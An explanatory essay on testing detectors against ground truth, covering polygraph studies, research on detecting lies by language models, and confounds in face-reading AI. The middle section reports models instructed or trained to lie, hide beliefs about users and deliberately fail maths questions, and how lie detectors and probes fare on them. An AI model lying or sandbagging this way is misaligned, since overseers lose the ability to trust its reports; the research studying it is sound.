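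Krapohl and colleagues also tested whether confessions select the easy cases. If they do, guilty people who confessed should have more deceptive-looking charts than guilty people who did not. They compared 177 people from US Army criminal investigations who had confessed with 61 who had not, but whose guilt other evidence had established, such as a urine test or a surveillance tape. A computer scored the charts so that examiners' expectations could not affect the scores. The two groups' average scores did not differ significantly.

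This is fair evidence that confessors and non-confessors have similar charts, at least among guilty people whom investigators caught. It cannot cover guilty people who passed the test and were never caught. It is also limited for innocent suspects, the group for whom Patrick and Iacono found the polygraph weakest, because Krapohl and colleagues found only 16 innocent cases that met their standard. When they counted inconclusive results as errors, the scoring did no better than chance on those 16. Some practitioners now consider the argument over. *does the polygraph work*, a page on a British polygraph website, says the criticism of confession studies fails, though it concedes that there is less evidence for clearing innocent people than for catching guilty ones.

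The psychologist David Lykken proposed a cleaner study. The FBI would give its usual polygraph tests but file the results away and interrogate nobody, and a panel would later work out the truth from all the other evidence. Krapohl and colleagues replied that the FBI was unlikely to ignore one of its tools when it had serious crimes to solve. The National Research Council committee agreed that the obstacles were serious, but noted that medical researchers had largely overcome similar ones. The committee found no field experiments on the polygraph's validity. It suggested, among other things, mixing the charts of foreign agents caught by other means with those of randomly chosen employees, and asking examiners to score them all blind.

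### Why deception by a language model is hard to label

Researchers who study lying by language models do not need confessions, because they can see everything the model reads and writes and can ask it the same question a thousand times. But while polygraph researchers can assume that a thief knows whether he took the money, it is often unclear whether a language model that makes a false statement holds any belief that the statement contradicts.

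Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that researchers lack the examples they need to test a deception detector. They are concerned with strategic deception, in which an AI system systematically tries to make someone believe something false in order to achieve a goal. They give three reasons why existing examples may not be suitable.

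Some apparent deception may be a reflex. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden has misled its owner, but it may simply have learned that whining opens the door. An experimenter could watch what the dog does when the owner is clearly sceptical. If it keeps whining in the same way, it is probably not thinking about what the owner believes. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice has probably learned a response to the name and is not trying to mislead her.

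In other examples, the model may be writing fiction. One prompt in MASK, a published honesty test, casts the model as a Secret Service agent guarding a facility under the White House, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that everything was secure and described its own ramrod posture and unwavering eyes, as a novelist would. MASK would label the answer dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to fool anyone. When they asked Gemini who would be most likely to write such prompts, it very often answered that it would be an AI safety researcher.

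A prompt may also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, and found it very hard to make Gemini say otherwise. By contrast, telling Gemini to stop roleplaying almost always ended the characters it played in MASK. If Gemini believed the prompt about its identity, its claim to be Qwen was an honest mistake, and a lie detector that flagged the claim would be wrong.

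One remedy is to label a statement deceptive whenever the reasoning that many recent models write before they answer reveals an intention to deceive. Smith and colleagues consider this sound for current models. But this method labels as honest any deception that the written reasoning does not reveal, so a program that merely spots talk of deceiving would get a perfect score. Smith and colleagues allow that a detector trained on simple lies might also work on strategic deception, but nobody can check this without examples.

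### The UK AI Security Institute's study

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tried to build a better set of lies in *Did you lie?*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. They define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. They surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly hiding. Many of those researchers had started from Llama 3.3 70B, which gives unreliable answers about itself. The ordinary version wrongly answered yes to four of 22 yes-or-no questions about its goals and training, including whether it had a hidden objective.

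Cooney and colleagues then tested lie detectors in two ways. In the easier test, they instructed models to lie, much as polygraph researchers assign volunteers a mock crime. They used 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They kept only trivia questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral instruction, which they took as evidence that it knew the answer. The model then answered under an instruction to be honest or one that led it to lie, for example through pressure, role-play or a direct order.

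For the harder test, they trained 13 models to lie, starting from two versions of Qwen. One kind treats its user as a woman. When it translates the user's account of a trip to the bakery into French, it uses feminine endings, and it writes in its reasoning that the user is female. If the user asks directly, it denies knowing their gender. Another kind deliberately makes mistakes on maths questions in English but not in other languages.

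The researchers wanted evidence that these models held the hidden beliefs and were not just repeating a trained denial. They discarded answers whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief, and tried the models on new kinds of question. One version of Qwen acted on its belief about the user's sex in 60 percent of new cases, and the other did so in 78 percent. The maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94 percent of new maths questions. This is better evidence than earlier researchers had, but it is still only probable that a model held the belief when it gave a particular answer.

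The study compared four detectors. The first is another language model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the whole exchange, including the reasoning, and rates how confident it is that the tested model lied. Two others are probes that score the tested model's internal activity. The Apollo probe, from earlier work, does this while the model gives its answer, and the Did-You-Lie probe, which Cooney and colleagues devised, does it while the model answers yes or no to whether it has just lied. The fourth, the unrelated-questions classifier, asks the model 50 irrelevant yes-or-no questions and looks for a pattern in how strongly it leans towards each answer.

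All four detectors tended to do better on instructed lies when the models were more capable. The three that do not read the reasoning did much worse on the trained models. The table gives their median balanced accuracy and accuracy index. Chance is 0.5 on both measures.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | Accuracy index, instructed lies | Accuracy index, trained lies |
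|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 85% | 52% | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 81% | 65% | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 85% | 50% | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo probe's performance fell partly because of its threshold. An accuracy index of 0.75 means it still usually gave lies higher scores than honest answers, but the threshold, which the researchers had set on ordinary text, no longer separated the two.

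To test whether training was responsible, Cooney and colleagues gave an ordinary Qwen model written instructions to hide what it knew about the user's sex. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions stayed close to chance, so they seem unable to detect this kind of lie whether the model is trained or instructed to tell it. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 85 percent, which suggests that training caused its drop.

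GPT-5.5 Pro did best on the trained models, with a balanced accuracy of 82 percent. But the researchers had kept only lies that showed in the reasoning, which GPT-5.5 Pro reads. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that this way of verifying the lies favoured GPT-5.5 Pro, a problem similar to that of the confession studies.

### Errors in the labels and the threshold

Cooney and colleagues also checked part of Liars' Bench, a published collection of honest and lying answers. In this part, someone who means harm asks a model a question about dangerous science, and a wrong answer counts as a lie if the model answers the question correctly in harmless settings. An AI checker disagreed with the answer key on 34 percent of the examples marked as lies by Llama 3.3 70B, and on 13 percent of those marked honest. Where the key is wrong, it may label a correct answer as a lie. The checker can also make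 mistakes, and Cooney and colleagues are unsure how much the labeling errors affect earlier results.

Researchers still rely on the collection. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) used it to study how much access to a model an auditor needs to detect its lies, so any errors in the labels it used would carry over into its answer.

A test can also go wrong when the labels are right. The researchers who introduced the Apollo probe reported that it caught at least 96 percent of lies at a false positive rate of 1 percent. To get that false positive rate, they should have averaged the scores of the tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes) within each honest answer, then set the threshold so that 1 percent of the answers exceeded it. According to Cooney and colleagues, the published code instead pooled the individual token scores from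 all the answers. With the threshold corrected, the same probe caught 73.2 percent of the same lies in a role-playing test, down from 96 percent.

### Proving a hidden belief

To include a lie in a test, researchers have to show that the model believes the opposite of what it said, which is already a form of lie detection. They can therefore collect only lies that some method has exposed, so they miss any lie told by a model that hid its belief from every method. For the same reason, field studies of the polygraph leave out guilty suspects who pass and never confess.

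Researchers can reduce the circularity by taking their evidence of the belief from a source the detector does not use. Cooney and colleagues did this for the probes, using the written reasoning to verify the lies and scoring the probes on activity outside it. Nobody yet knows whether a lie that shows in one place is also easier to detect elsewhere. If it is, even these lies are easier to catch than the ones a developer should worry about.

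Other evidence of what a model believes also has weaknesses. Researchers can ask the model the same question in another setting, but its beliefs may change with the setting. They can point to what they trained it to believe, but training may have taught it only an automatic response. They can look for the belief in its internal activity, but getting reliable evidence that way has been hard so far.

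How much this matters depends on what a developer wants from the detector. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope from a strong one. The weak hope is that lie detectors will be one useful tool among several for auditing a model. To test that, researchers need only show that the model does something harmful, such as deliberately failing maths questions, and that the detector helps auditors notice it. A detector that picked up general misbehaviour instead of lying would still be useful.

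The strong hope is that a detector will support confident claims about what a model believes, for example that there is at least a 95 percent probability that the model does not believe it is pursuing a certain goal. A developer might rest a safety argument on such a claim, and testing it requires proof of the model's hidden beliefs. Cooney and colleagues consider the weak hope plausible and the strong hope well out of reach. On GLM 5.1, one of the most capable models they tested, the best detector that did not use the model's reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 91 percent at detecting lies, but the researchers had instructed the model to tell them.

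## What an AI that reads faces has learned to recognise

A test built on correct labels can still measure something other than what its name suggests. Suppose researchers know which men in a set of photographs have committed crimes, but all the criminals are wearing black hats and all the other men white ones. A program that learned the colour of the hats would classify every photograph correctly and be useless for finding criminals. The hat colour is a confound, a difference between the groups that produces the result in place of the property claimed. *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion* (Bowyer, King and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to explain how recent programs scored so well at recognising criminals.

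Confounds in real studies of face-reading AI can be hard to see. They include the format of an image file, a slight smile and the height at which somebody held a phone. A neural network can use any consistent difference between two sets of pictures, and its developers often can't tell which one it used without further experiments.

### The criminal face before computers

Galton looked for the face criminals had in common by averaging portraits. In the 1870s the prison authorities gave him photographs of convicts sorted by type of crime. He lined up the eyes and exposed each portrait on the same photographic plate for a fraction of the usual time, so that shared features would build up and individual ones would fade. The composite faces looked better than the individual ones. Galton decided that they showed "not the criminal, but the man who is liable to fall into crime".

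But an average can hide how a group differs from other people. If half of all thieves had very long noses and the other half very short ones, their composite would have an ordinary nose. Galton's portraits were evidence against a single criminal face, but properly testing Lombroso's criminal type required measuring individual convicts and other men.

*The English Convict* (1913), by the English prison doctor Charles Goring, tested whether criminals were a distinct physical type. Goring compared the measurements of about 3,000 convicts with those of students, soldiers and hospital patients, and compared burglars, forgers and other kinds of convict with each other. He found no criminal type. He remarked that head measurements better indicated whether an undergraduate was at an English or a Scottish university than whether he would become a professor or a felon.

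Any two groups of people differ slightly, so a difference between convicts and other men means little unless it is larger than the one between two groups of law-abiding men. Goring found that most convicts were shorter and lighter than other men, and he thought they had largely inherited this inferiority. Poverty could also explain it, if poor boys ate badly and poor men went to prison more often.

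In 1924 the American psychologists Glen Cleeton and Frederick Knight tested the methods of character analysts, who then advised employers on whom to hire. They chose students whose close friends could rate them on traits such as leadership, will power and sound judgment. They then measured the physical features the analysts associated with each trait, and asked strangers to rate the same students by their appearance.

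The measurements had essentially no relation to the friends' ratings. The strangers agreed with each other fairly well, but their ratings also had little relation to the friends' ratings. Friends can be wrong about each other, so their ratings were an imperfect ground truth. Still, the strangers evidently shared an idea of what a leader looks like, and an employer with the same idea might promote people who fit it.

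### Criminals and the sources of their photographs

Wu and Zhang's *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions* (2017) reprints their much-criticised 2016 paper on recognising criminals, with a reply to the critics. They collected identity photographs of 1,856 Chinese men between 18 and 55 with no facial hair or scars, and labelled 730 of them criminals. They say they expected modern methods to refute physiognomy, but their best program, a neural network, classified 89.5 percent of the faces correctly, with an accuracy index of 0.95. Calling every man law-abiding would have been right 61 percent of the time.

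The labels were less reliable than the paper suggested. It described the criminals as convicted, but 330 of the 730 were wanted suspects whose pictures the Chinese authorities had published. Wu and Zhang conceded in their reply that taking convictions at face value as ground truth was "a serious oversight". *El tenebroso pasado de los algoritmos* (Revista de la Universidad de México, 2020) says that, besides the possible prejudice of police and juries, heavy policing of particular communities and unequal access to lawyers affect whom the courts convict.

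The source of the photographs was a more basic problem. A city police department supplied the pictures of the other 400 criminals, while Wu and Zhang took the 1,126 pictures of law-abiding men from the internet, mostly from the websites of organisations such as estate agents and law firms. Bowyer and colleagues point out that any difference between the police and website photographs would match the criminal label exactly, and the network would use it to tell the two groups apart.

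Wu and Zhang had tried to rule this out. In one test they assigned the labels at random and trained the programs again. Accuracy fell to 48 percent, which suggests that the programs had not simply memorised quirks of a small set of faces. But a program that relied on a confound, like the black-hat program, would also pass this test, because shuffling the labels also breaks the link between the label and the source of the photograph.

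Wu and Zhang also added random noise to the pictures to hide any trace of the camera, and the network's accuracy fell to 76.9 percent. They then trained simpler programs on only the positions of points such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, which do not depend on the camera. These programs were up to 84 percent accurate, and 77 to 79 percent accurate with heavy noise. This is Wu and Zhang's best evidence that the programs were using the face, but it doesn't show that they were using its permanent shape.

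The criminals' faces differed from the others mainly around the mouth. By the averages in the paper, the angle between the tip of the nose and the two corners of the mouth was 23 percent smaller for the criminals, and their upper lips were 20 percent more curved. (The paper's text swaps these percentages.) The inner corners of their eyes were 6 percent closer together. Critics suggested that the program was detecting smiles, which stretch the mouth and flatten the upper lip. Wu and Zhang answered that they had controlled for obvious expressions, and that their Chinese students and colleagues saw no smile in the typical law-abiding faces, only a more relaxed look. But a relaxed look would be enough for the program to tell the groups apart, and a man posing for his law firm's website has a reason to look relaxed. Wu and Zhang admitted that they had not controlled for expressions this faint.

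Critics also noticed the clothes. In his Scientific American essay *Can We Read a Person's Character from Facial Images?*, the psychologist Alexander Todorov points out that the criminals in the published examples wore T-shirts and the other men wore suits. Wu and Zhang replied that they had cropped the pictures to the face, though they wrote in their paper that the crop kept the upper neck. They apologised for not controlling for social class, which they had no information on, and guessed that doing so would lower accuracy.

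They also repeated Galton's result, without mentioning him, when they averaged the faces in each group and got two almost indistinguishable composites. They explained this by saying that criminals' faces vary more, while law-abiding faces cluster around an average, which they called a law of normality. But the clustering might equally come from the photographs, if men on company websites all adopt much the same pleasant expression.

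In their reply, Wu and Zhang said they were really interested in whether a machine could copy people's first impressions of strangers. They had found that 50 Chinese students tended to agree with the program about which typical faces looked criminal. But a program that copies first impressions has learned a stereotype, whereas the original paper claimed evidence for the "validity of automated face-induced inference on criminality". Wu and Zhang opposed any practical use of the program. They calculated that because crime is rare, a man it flagged would have only a 4.39 percent chance of being a criminal. That calculation assumes the measured accuracy is correct, so it does not answer the objection about the photographs.

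Bowyer and colleagues examined a second program, by Hashemi and Hall, with a reported accuracy of 97 percent. Its 5,000 criminal faces were American police mugshots, and its 5,000 other faces came from five collections that researchers use to develop face software. All the mugshots were printed photographs digitised with one model of Kodak camera, while all the others were direct photographs of people. The two sets were in different file formats. The mugshots were originally black and white, while Hashemi and Hall converted the others from colour.

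Hashemi and Hall acknowledged that the two sets of photos came from different sources, but thought this might have helped the program only slightly. Bowyer and colleagues think it explains the whole result. American police also take mugshots on arrest, so some of those labelled criminal may never have committed a crime. One of the two researchers, Hashemi or Hall, told Bowyer and colleagues that the pair had agreed with the journal to retract the paper.

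Bowyer and colleagues argue that nobody could ever build a program that recognises criminals by their faces. They imagine photographs of one man before he thinks of committing a crime, while he plans it, after he commits it, in prison and after his release, and ask which of them a developer should label criminal. His face doesn't change when he forms the plan or when a court convicts him. What counts as a crime also depends on the place and the year, as with marijuana in the United States.

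This is a convincing argument against a visible mark of criminality, but it doesn't rule out better-than-chance prediction. Courts convict many more men than women, and a photograph usually shows a person's sex, so a program that had learned only to recognise men would beat chance in a mixed crowd. It would have no incremental validity, though, for anyone who had already looked at the photograph.

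### Sexual orientation from dating photographs

Wang and Kosinski (2018), in *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation*, avoided the most obvious problem with the criminal studies by taking both groups from the same American dating website. They used 35,326 photographs and labelled them from the users' own profiles. They cropped each one to the face and put it through VGG-Face, a network that other researchers had built to recognise individuals. VGG-Face turns a face into a long list of numbers, and Wang and Kosinski trained a simple classifier on those numbers.

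Given one photograph each of a gay man and a straight man, the classifier picked out the gay man 81 percent of the time. For women, its accuracy was 71 percent. Human judges did much worse, at 61 percent for men and 54 percent for women. With five photographs of each person, the classifier's accuracy rose to 91 percent for men and 83 percent for women.

Wang and Kosinski thought the classifier was partly using the shape of the face. On average, the gay men had narrower jaws and longer noses than the straight men, and the lesbians had larger jaws than the straight women. They linked this to a theory that exposure to hormones in the womb influences both sexual orientation and the face. The classifier reached an accuracy index of 0.75 for men and 0.63 for women from the outline of the face alone, which they considered difficult to change by grooming. According to Undark's *Facing Facts* (2017),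 public protest led the journal's editors to re-examine the paper after the journal had accepted it.

Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell, in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, began with the composite faces that Wang and Kosinski published. Galton's technique of averaging faces proved useful for finding confounds. The average straight woman seemed to be wearing eyeshadow, unlike the average lesbian. The average gay man had glasses, and the average straight man had more facial hair and darker skin.

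They then surveyed 8,000 Americans, asking 77 yes-or-no questions about such things. Straight men under 31 were 75 percent more likely than gay men of that age to have a beard, moustache or goatee, but the difference disappeared among men in their forties, which suggests that it comes from fashion rather than hormones. Straight men were also more likely to work outdoors, which would explain darker skin.

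They used these answers to build a classifier that needed no photographs. Given one straight and one lesbian woman, guessing that the one who wears eyeshadow is straight, and guessing at random when both or neither wear it, was right 63 percent of the time. Adding six more questions, on make-up, lipstick, long hair, short hair, glasses and outdoor work, raised this to 70 percent, almost the same as the 71 percent Wang and Kosinski's classifier achieved for women. They gave no such figure for men, for whom the photographs had worked better. The result shows that grooming carries enough information to match Wang and Kosinski's classifier for women, but not that their classifier used it.

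They attributed the difference in face shape to camera angle. A photograph taken from slightly below makes the chin look larger and the nose shorter, and one taken from above does the opposite. If straight men tend to hold the phone lower, their jaws will look larger. The evidence for this was fairly thin, since it came mostly from details of the composites, such as how visible the nostrils were.

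Kosinski and Wang replied in *Author Note*, last updated in 2022, that VGG-Face was trained to recognise the same person in different pictures, so it should ignore passing details such as expression. But Agüera y Arcas and colleagues report a test by another researcher, Tom White, in which a classifier using VGG-Face's output told happy from neutral expressions 92 percent of the time and picked out faces turned to the right every time. The output therefore still contained information about expression and pose, even though VGG-Face was trained to recognise people across different pictures.

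Kosinski and Wang also said that the classifier worked about as well on Facebook photographs. This is good evidence that it hadn't just learned the quirks of one website, but people choose their Facebook pictures too. Kosinski and Wang then argued that the dating photographs can't have been especially revealing, because human judges did no better with them than with standardised laboratory ones. That shows only that people couldn't see the clues, and elsewhere in the reply Kosinski and Wang say that algorithms can detect clues that people miss.

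Researchers disagree about how well people can judge sexual orientation from a face. Todorov's essay describes an early study in which guesses were about 58 percent accurate for pictures from online dating sites, but only 52 percent accurate for pictures posted by friends. *Evidence for the Absence of Stimulus Quality Differences* argues that people can make this judgment, and counts about 22 published articles in which they beat chance using photographs of faces or parts of faces.

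In a master's thesis at the University of Pretoria, *A Replication Study*, Leuner (2018) repeated the work with 20,910 photographs from dating sites in many countries. Leuner also shrank each photograph to five by five pixels, leaving 25 blocks of colour with no visible eyes, nose or mouth. The table gives the accuracy index for one photograph of each person, with the critics' questionnaire for comparison.

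| Information used | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Human judges (Wang and Kosinski) | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| VGG-Face (Wang and Kosinski) | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| VGG-Face (Leuner) | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Positions of facial features (Leuner) | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| 25 blocks of colour (Leuner) | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Seven yes-or-no answers, no photograph (Agüera y Arcas and colleagues) | not given | 0.70 |

The blocks of colour did nearly as well as VGG-Face and at least as well as the positions of the facial features. They could still show, for example, skin tone or a dark beard, but not the shape of a jaw.

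Leuner's data also had a problem similar to the one in the criminal studies. All the photographs of straight people came from one general dating site, while about nine in ten of the photographs of gay people that Leuner downloaded came from two other sites, one for gay men and one for gay women. Leuner did not restrict the sample by country or race, so the sites might differ in their users as well as in how they process images. The classifiers could therefore have learned, in part, to tell the sites apart.

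Some of Leuner's other tests support Wang and Kosinski. When he balanced the groups so that equal numbers of gay and straight men had facial hair, the index for men was almost unchanged at 0.67. The result was the same for glasses. So neither facial hair nor glasses alone explains the accuracy, at least for men.

Leuner's test of altered portraits is much weaker, though his abstract concludes from it that deliberate changes in appearance don't affect the classifiers. The critics had photographed themselves twice, once to look stereotypically straight and once to look stereotypically gay. All three of Leuner's classifiers gave each person the same label both times, and he put the chance of a coincidence at one in 512. But the test covered only three people, and a classifier that gave everybody the same label would also have passed. Leuner notes that the similar lighting, backgrounds and clothes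 may have helped the colour classifier.

Leuner also reported that head angle was not correlated with sexual orientation, but his figures show weak correlations, up to 0.10 for women and 0.16 for men. He had already discarded pictures with the head tilted up or down by more than 10 degrees, which would hide some of the effect the critics described. In his data, the eyes were the most useful feature, and the outline of the face, on which Wang and Kosinski based much of their case, was among the least useful.

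Leuner left open how much of the accuracy came from the face and how much from presentation. Dawei Wang (2022), in *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation*, went further by masking dating photographs until only a thin border of background remained. Classifiers using only that border, or only three numbers giving the overall brightness of red, green and blue, predicted orientation better than chance. The gay men's pictures were brighter on average.

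Kosinski and Wang list the studies by Leuner and Dawei Wang as successful replications. Both studies confirmed that computers can predict sexual orientation from dating photographs, but they also made it less convincing that face shape explains the predictions.

The original data are also disputed. The statistician Andrew Gelman's blog post *Gayface Data Replicability Problems* passes on an anonymous reanalysis of the files that Wang and Kosinski posted online. According to the reanalysis, the selection procedure described in the paper could not have produced the number of gay men and lesbians in the published sample, and the accuracy index was below 0.57 after the order of the data was shuffled. An index that low would also be expected if the shuffling had accidentally separated the faces from their labels. Gelman says he has not checked the data himself.

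On the evidence so far, the photographs people choose for dating sites carry information about their sexual orientation, but nobody has shown that much of it comes from bone structure. Kosinski and Wang argue that the threat to privacy remains even if the whole difference comes from grooming and lifestyle, because many of those choices are unconscious. They are right about photographs of the kind they studied. But Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018), in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, object to treating judgments of orientation from photographs as biological measurements, because those judgments depend on a social setting in which people signal who they are.

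### Personality scores for MBA graduates

The same question arises when researchers use faces to predict careers. In the National Bureau of Economic Research working paper *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2026) scored photographs of 96,000 graduates of American business schools on the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The scores predicted graduates' pay, job changes, promotions and the rank of their school. They say the scores predict about as well as race, attractiveness and educational background do.

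The graduates, whose pictures came mainly from LinkedIn, took no personality test. Their personality scores come from a network that other researchers had trained on photographs of people who had filled in a personality questionnaire. In that earlier work, the correlation between the network's scores and people's own answers ranged from 0.14 to 0.36 across traits. A correlation of 0.36 accounts for about 13 percent of the variation between people, and one of 0.14 for about 2 percent. Guenzel and colleagues compare these figures with the correlation between people's answers and their coworkers' opinions of them, which is 0.30 to 0.41.

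An earlier draft, by Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2024), gives the size of the effects. They weighted the five scores by how well each predicted pay, ranked the graduates by the weighted total, and compared the top fifth with the bottom fifth. The table shows the differences in pay in the first job after graduation.

| Comparison | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Top and bottom fifths, nothing else taken into account | 8.4% | 11.8% |
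| After allowing for school, race, age, attractiveness and features of the image | 4.3% | 4.7% |
| After also allowing for type of job | 2.8% | 4.2% |
| Gap between Black and white graduates | 3.5% | 7.3% |

These are averages over large groups, and according to the draft, most of the variation in careers remains unexplained. The pay figures are estimates that a data company calculated from facts such as employer, position, location and seniority, so they cannot show whether someone negotiated a higher salary than another person in an apparently identical job.

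Guenzel and colleagues propose three ways a face might come to reflect personality. Genes influence both facial features and personality. Hormones, before and after birth, may also affect both. The way others see a person's face, and the way that person sees it, may shape their character. For example, people expect adults with childlike faces to be warm and submissive, and those adults may become more agreeable as a result. Guenzel and colleagues leave it to other researchers to find out which of these operates.

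In all three cases the score reflects personality, and personality affects the career. But employers might also react directly to the face. Two graduates might have identical personalities, but one has a face that interviewers read as confident. If that gets her the better job, a program that gives such faces a high score for extraversion will predict her pay correctly while being wrong about her personality.

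This is plausible. Todorov writes that people prefer to vote for politicians who look competent and to invest with people who look trustworthy. Guenzel and colleagues took account of attractiveness, but a face can look competent without being attractive. The draft treats how others perceive a person's personality as a separate question outside its scope.

Spanton and Guest (2022), in *Measuring Trustworthiness or Automating Physiognomy?*, criticise a similar confusion in a study of historical portraits by Safra and colleagues. Safra's team trained a program to copy people's ratings of how trustworthy faces look, then applied it to portraits painted between 1500 and 2000. The scores rose over time, which the team took as a sign that social trust had risen. Spanton and Guest object that looking trustworthy and trusting other people are different things. Guenzel's network has a better starting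 point, because its developers trained it on people's answers about themselves. But the answers were only weakly related to the scores, so the scores could largely reflect something else about a face.

Some evidence supports the personality explanation. In the draft, conscientiousness went with a higher-ranked school and extraversion with a lower-ranked one, much as in earlier research that used questionnaires. The scores from LinkedIn photographs were close to those from school directory photographs taken eight years earlier on average, so the network was not just responding to one day's lighting. But this is evidence only of reliability, since an employer's reaction to a face could be equally stable.

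The 2026 paper also reports that graduates tend to enter occupations that value their supposed traits, and earn more when the match is good. We would expect this if the scores measured personality, but also if sales managers hired people who looked outgoing and accountancy firms hired people who looked careful.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving some of the graduates a personality questionnaire. If the photo score still predicted pay among people with the same answers, personality as the questionnaire measures it would not be the reason. Researchers could also ask strangers to rate how competent or outgoing each face looks, then test whether the ratings and photo score together predict pay better than the ratings alone.

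If employers' reactions produce the correlation, a company that hired by photo score would be automating a prejudice and then citing its results as proof of accuracy. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that the researchers do not think the study supports using such scores in employment decisions.

### Checks that separate the explanations

The most direct check is to photograph both groups in the same way. In a study described in Todorov's essay, people guessed whether somebody was rich or poor, and were right about 57 percent of the time from dating photographs and 51.5 percent of the time from photographs taken under standardised conditions. For criminality, a researcher would need photographs that one office had taken of everybody before any of them were arrested. For the business graduates, school directory photographs come closer to this standard than LinkedIn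 photographs do.

Where that is impossible, researchers can alter the images. Removing the face and keeping the background, as Dawei Wang did, shows whether the background contains a confound that a program could use. It doesn't show that the original program relied on it, since a program might use the face when there is one. To test that, researchers have to keep the program fixed and change only the suspected confound, for instance by photographing several hundred people with and without glasses, and from above and below. If the scores change with the camera angle, the program is not measuring bone structure. Leuner's test with the critics' portraits had the right design but needed far more people.

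Comparing a network with a simple baseline takes much less work. Its developers can check how well age, sex, clothing or the picture's average brightness predicts the same label before they credit the network with reading character. The seven questions served as such a baseline for sexual orientation. Bowyer and colleagues ran a similar test with 1,721 mugshots from the collection that Hashemi and Hall had named as their source, and the same number of photographs from a standard set of faces from the web. An old and simple method, which records only the direction of edges in small patches of an image, told the two sets apart accurately. A powerful network's success on such data is therefore no evidence that it has found anything subtle.

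Finally, researchers can test the program on data from another source that does not share the suspected confound. Wu and Zhang could have trained their network on the wanted suspects and some of the law-abiding men, then tested it on the city police photographs and the remaining law-abiding men. They could also have trained it to tell the wanted suspects from the men in the city police photographs. Both groups had the label "criminal", so if the network could separate them almost as well as it separated criminals from the law-abiding men, it was probably recognising where the pictures came from. Goring had made the same kind of comparison with his English and Scottish undergraduates.

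## From test results to real use: new settings, rare cases and thresholds

A test with correct labels and no confound can still give poor results in real use. Researchers measure its accuracy on one group of people under one set of conditions, and a police force or an employer then uses it on other people under other conditions. The trait or behavior it is meant to detect may also be much rarer among those people. If so, most of the people it flags may be innocent, even if its error rates are the same as in the study.

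The polygraph is the best example, because dozens of studies have tested its accuracy and the committee that reviewed them worked out what their results would mean for an agency screening its staff.

### The polygraph's accuracy in studies

The National Research Council committee found 57 polygraph studies good enough to analyse. Fifty were laboratory studies of volunteers. These covered 3,099 examinations and gave 52 sets of results, with a median accuracy index of 0.86. The middle half of the results lay between 0.81 and 0.91. The other seven studies used charts from real investigations, and their median was 0.89.

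The committee thought that neither luck nor flaws in the studies could plausibly explain results so far above chance. But the results varied widely across studies. When about 10 percent of truthful people failed the test, the share of liars who failed ranged from 43 to 100 percent. The committee tried to explain the differences by test format and by the studies' size, quality, funding and date, with little success. An agency therefore has no good way to tell which of these results its own examiners would match.

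People who quote the committee often treat its index as the percentage of correct results, which the committee had warned against. In CREST's *The Polygraph*, a podcast debate from a British centre for security research, the forensic psychiatrist Don Grubin says the committee reported an accuracy of 80 to 90 percent for single-issue tests. If the threshold is set so that the test does equally well on liars and truthful people, an index of 0.9 means it correctly classifies about 82 percent of each group, and an index of 0.8 means about 72.5 percent.

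### Why the committee thought the figures too high

The committee concluded that even for tests about a specific incident, the 57 studies "almost certainly" overstate how accurate the polygraph is in the field. Much of its argument came from medicine, where new tests seldom do as well in general use as they did in early trials. Developers usually try a test on patients who definitely have the disease and people who definitely do not, with fresh samples and expert technicians. Doctors then use it on patients who are in the early stages of the disease, have other illnesses, or take drugs that interfere with the result.

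Laboratory studies of the polygraph resemble those early trials. The volunteers are mostly students, military trainees and other people who are easy to recruit. They take the test during or just after the mock crime, before they can forget it or feel less strongly about it. The equipment and examiners are usually better than those the police have. The seven field studies avoid these problems, but their researchers had to judge guilt from evidence such as confessions, which can make a poor test look accurate.

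The higher stakes of a real case could make the test more or less accurate. A thief facing prison may react more strongly to the question about the theft than a student with only a small reward to lose, and so be easier to catch. But the threat of prison may also frighten an innocent suspect into failing. Only one laboratory study gave volunteers something to lose outside the test room, and it was too small to settle the matter. The committee's view that the figures are too high is therefore a judgment, though a well-reasoned one.

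### From suspects to employees

The committee refused to extend these results to employee screening. A question about a stolen ring is much more specific than a comparison question about ever having stolen anything. But in screening, the relevant question may be whether the employee has had any unauthorised foreign contacts, which is almost as general as the comparison questions. The two kinds of question may then produce similar reactions in both liars and truthful people.

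There is very little direct evidence about screening. In the best of three US Department of Defense studies of a screening test for espionage and sabotage, the accuracy index was 0.90. But when a truthful volunteer failed, the examiner questioned him further to find another explanation for his reactions, and the researchers could then drop him from the study. Nobody looked for similar reasons to drop liars who failed, so the results left out some of the test's mistakes while keeping its successes.

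Only one study covered real screening. Examiners asked 769 applicants for security jobs at Atlanta's airport about convictions, bankruptcies and recent marijuana use, and the accuracy index was 0.81. The study fell short of the committee's minimum standard of quality. Convictions and bankruptcies are also on public record, unlike undetected spying.

In several mock screening studies, examiners could tell that people were lying but not which of their answers was false. An examiner who relies on the chart to choose what to ask next may therefore ask about the wrong subject. A spy could then satisfy the examiner by admitting to something minor on that subject.

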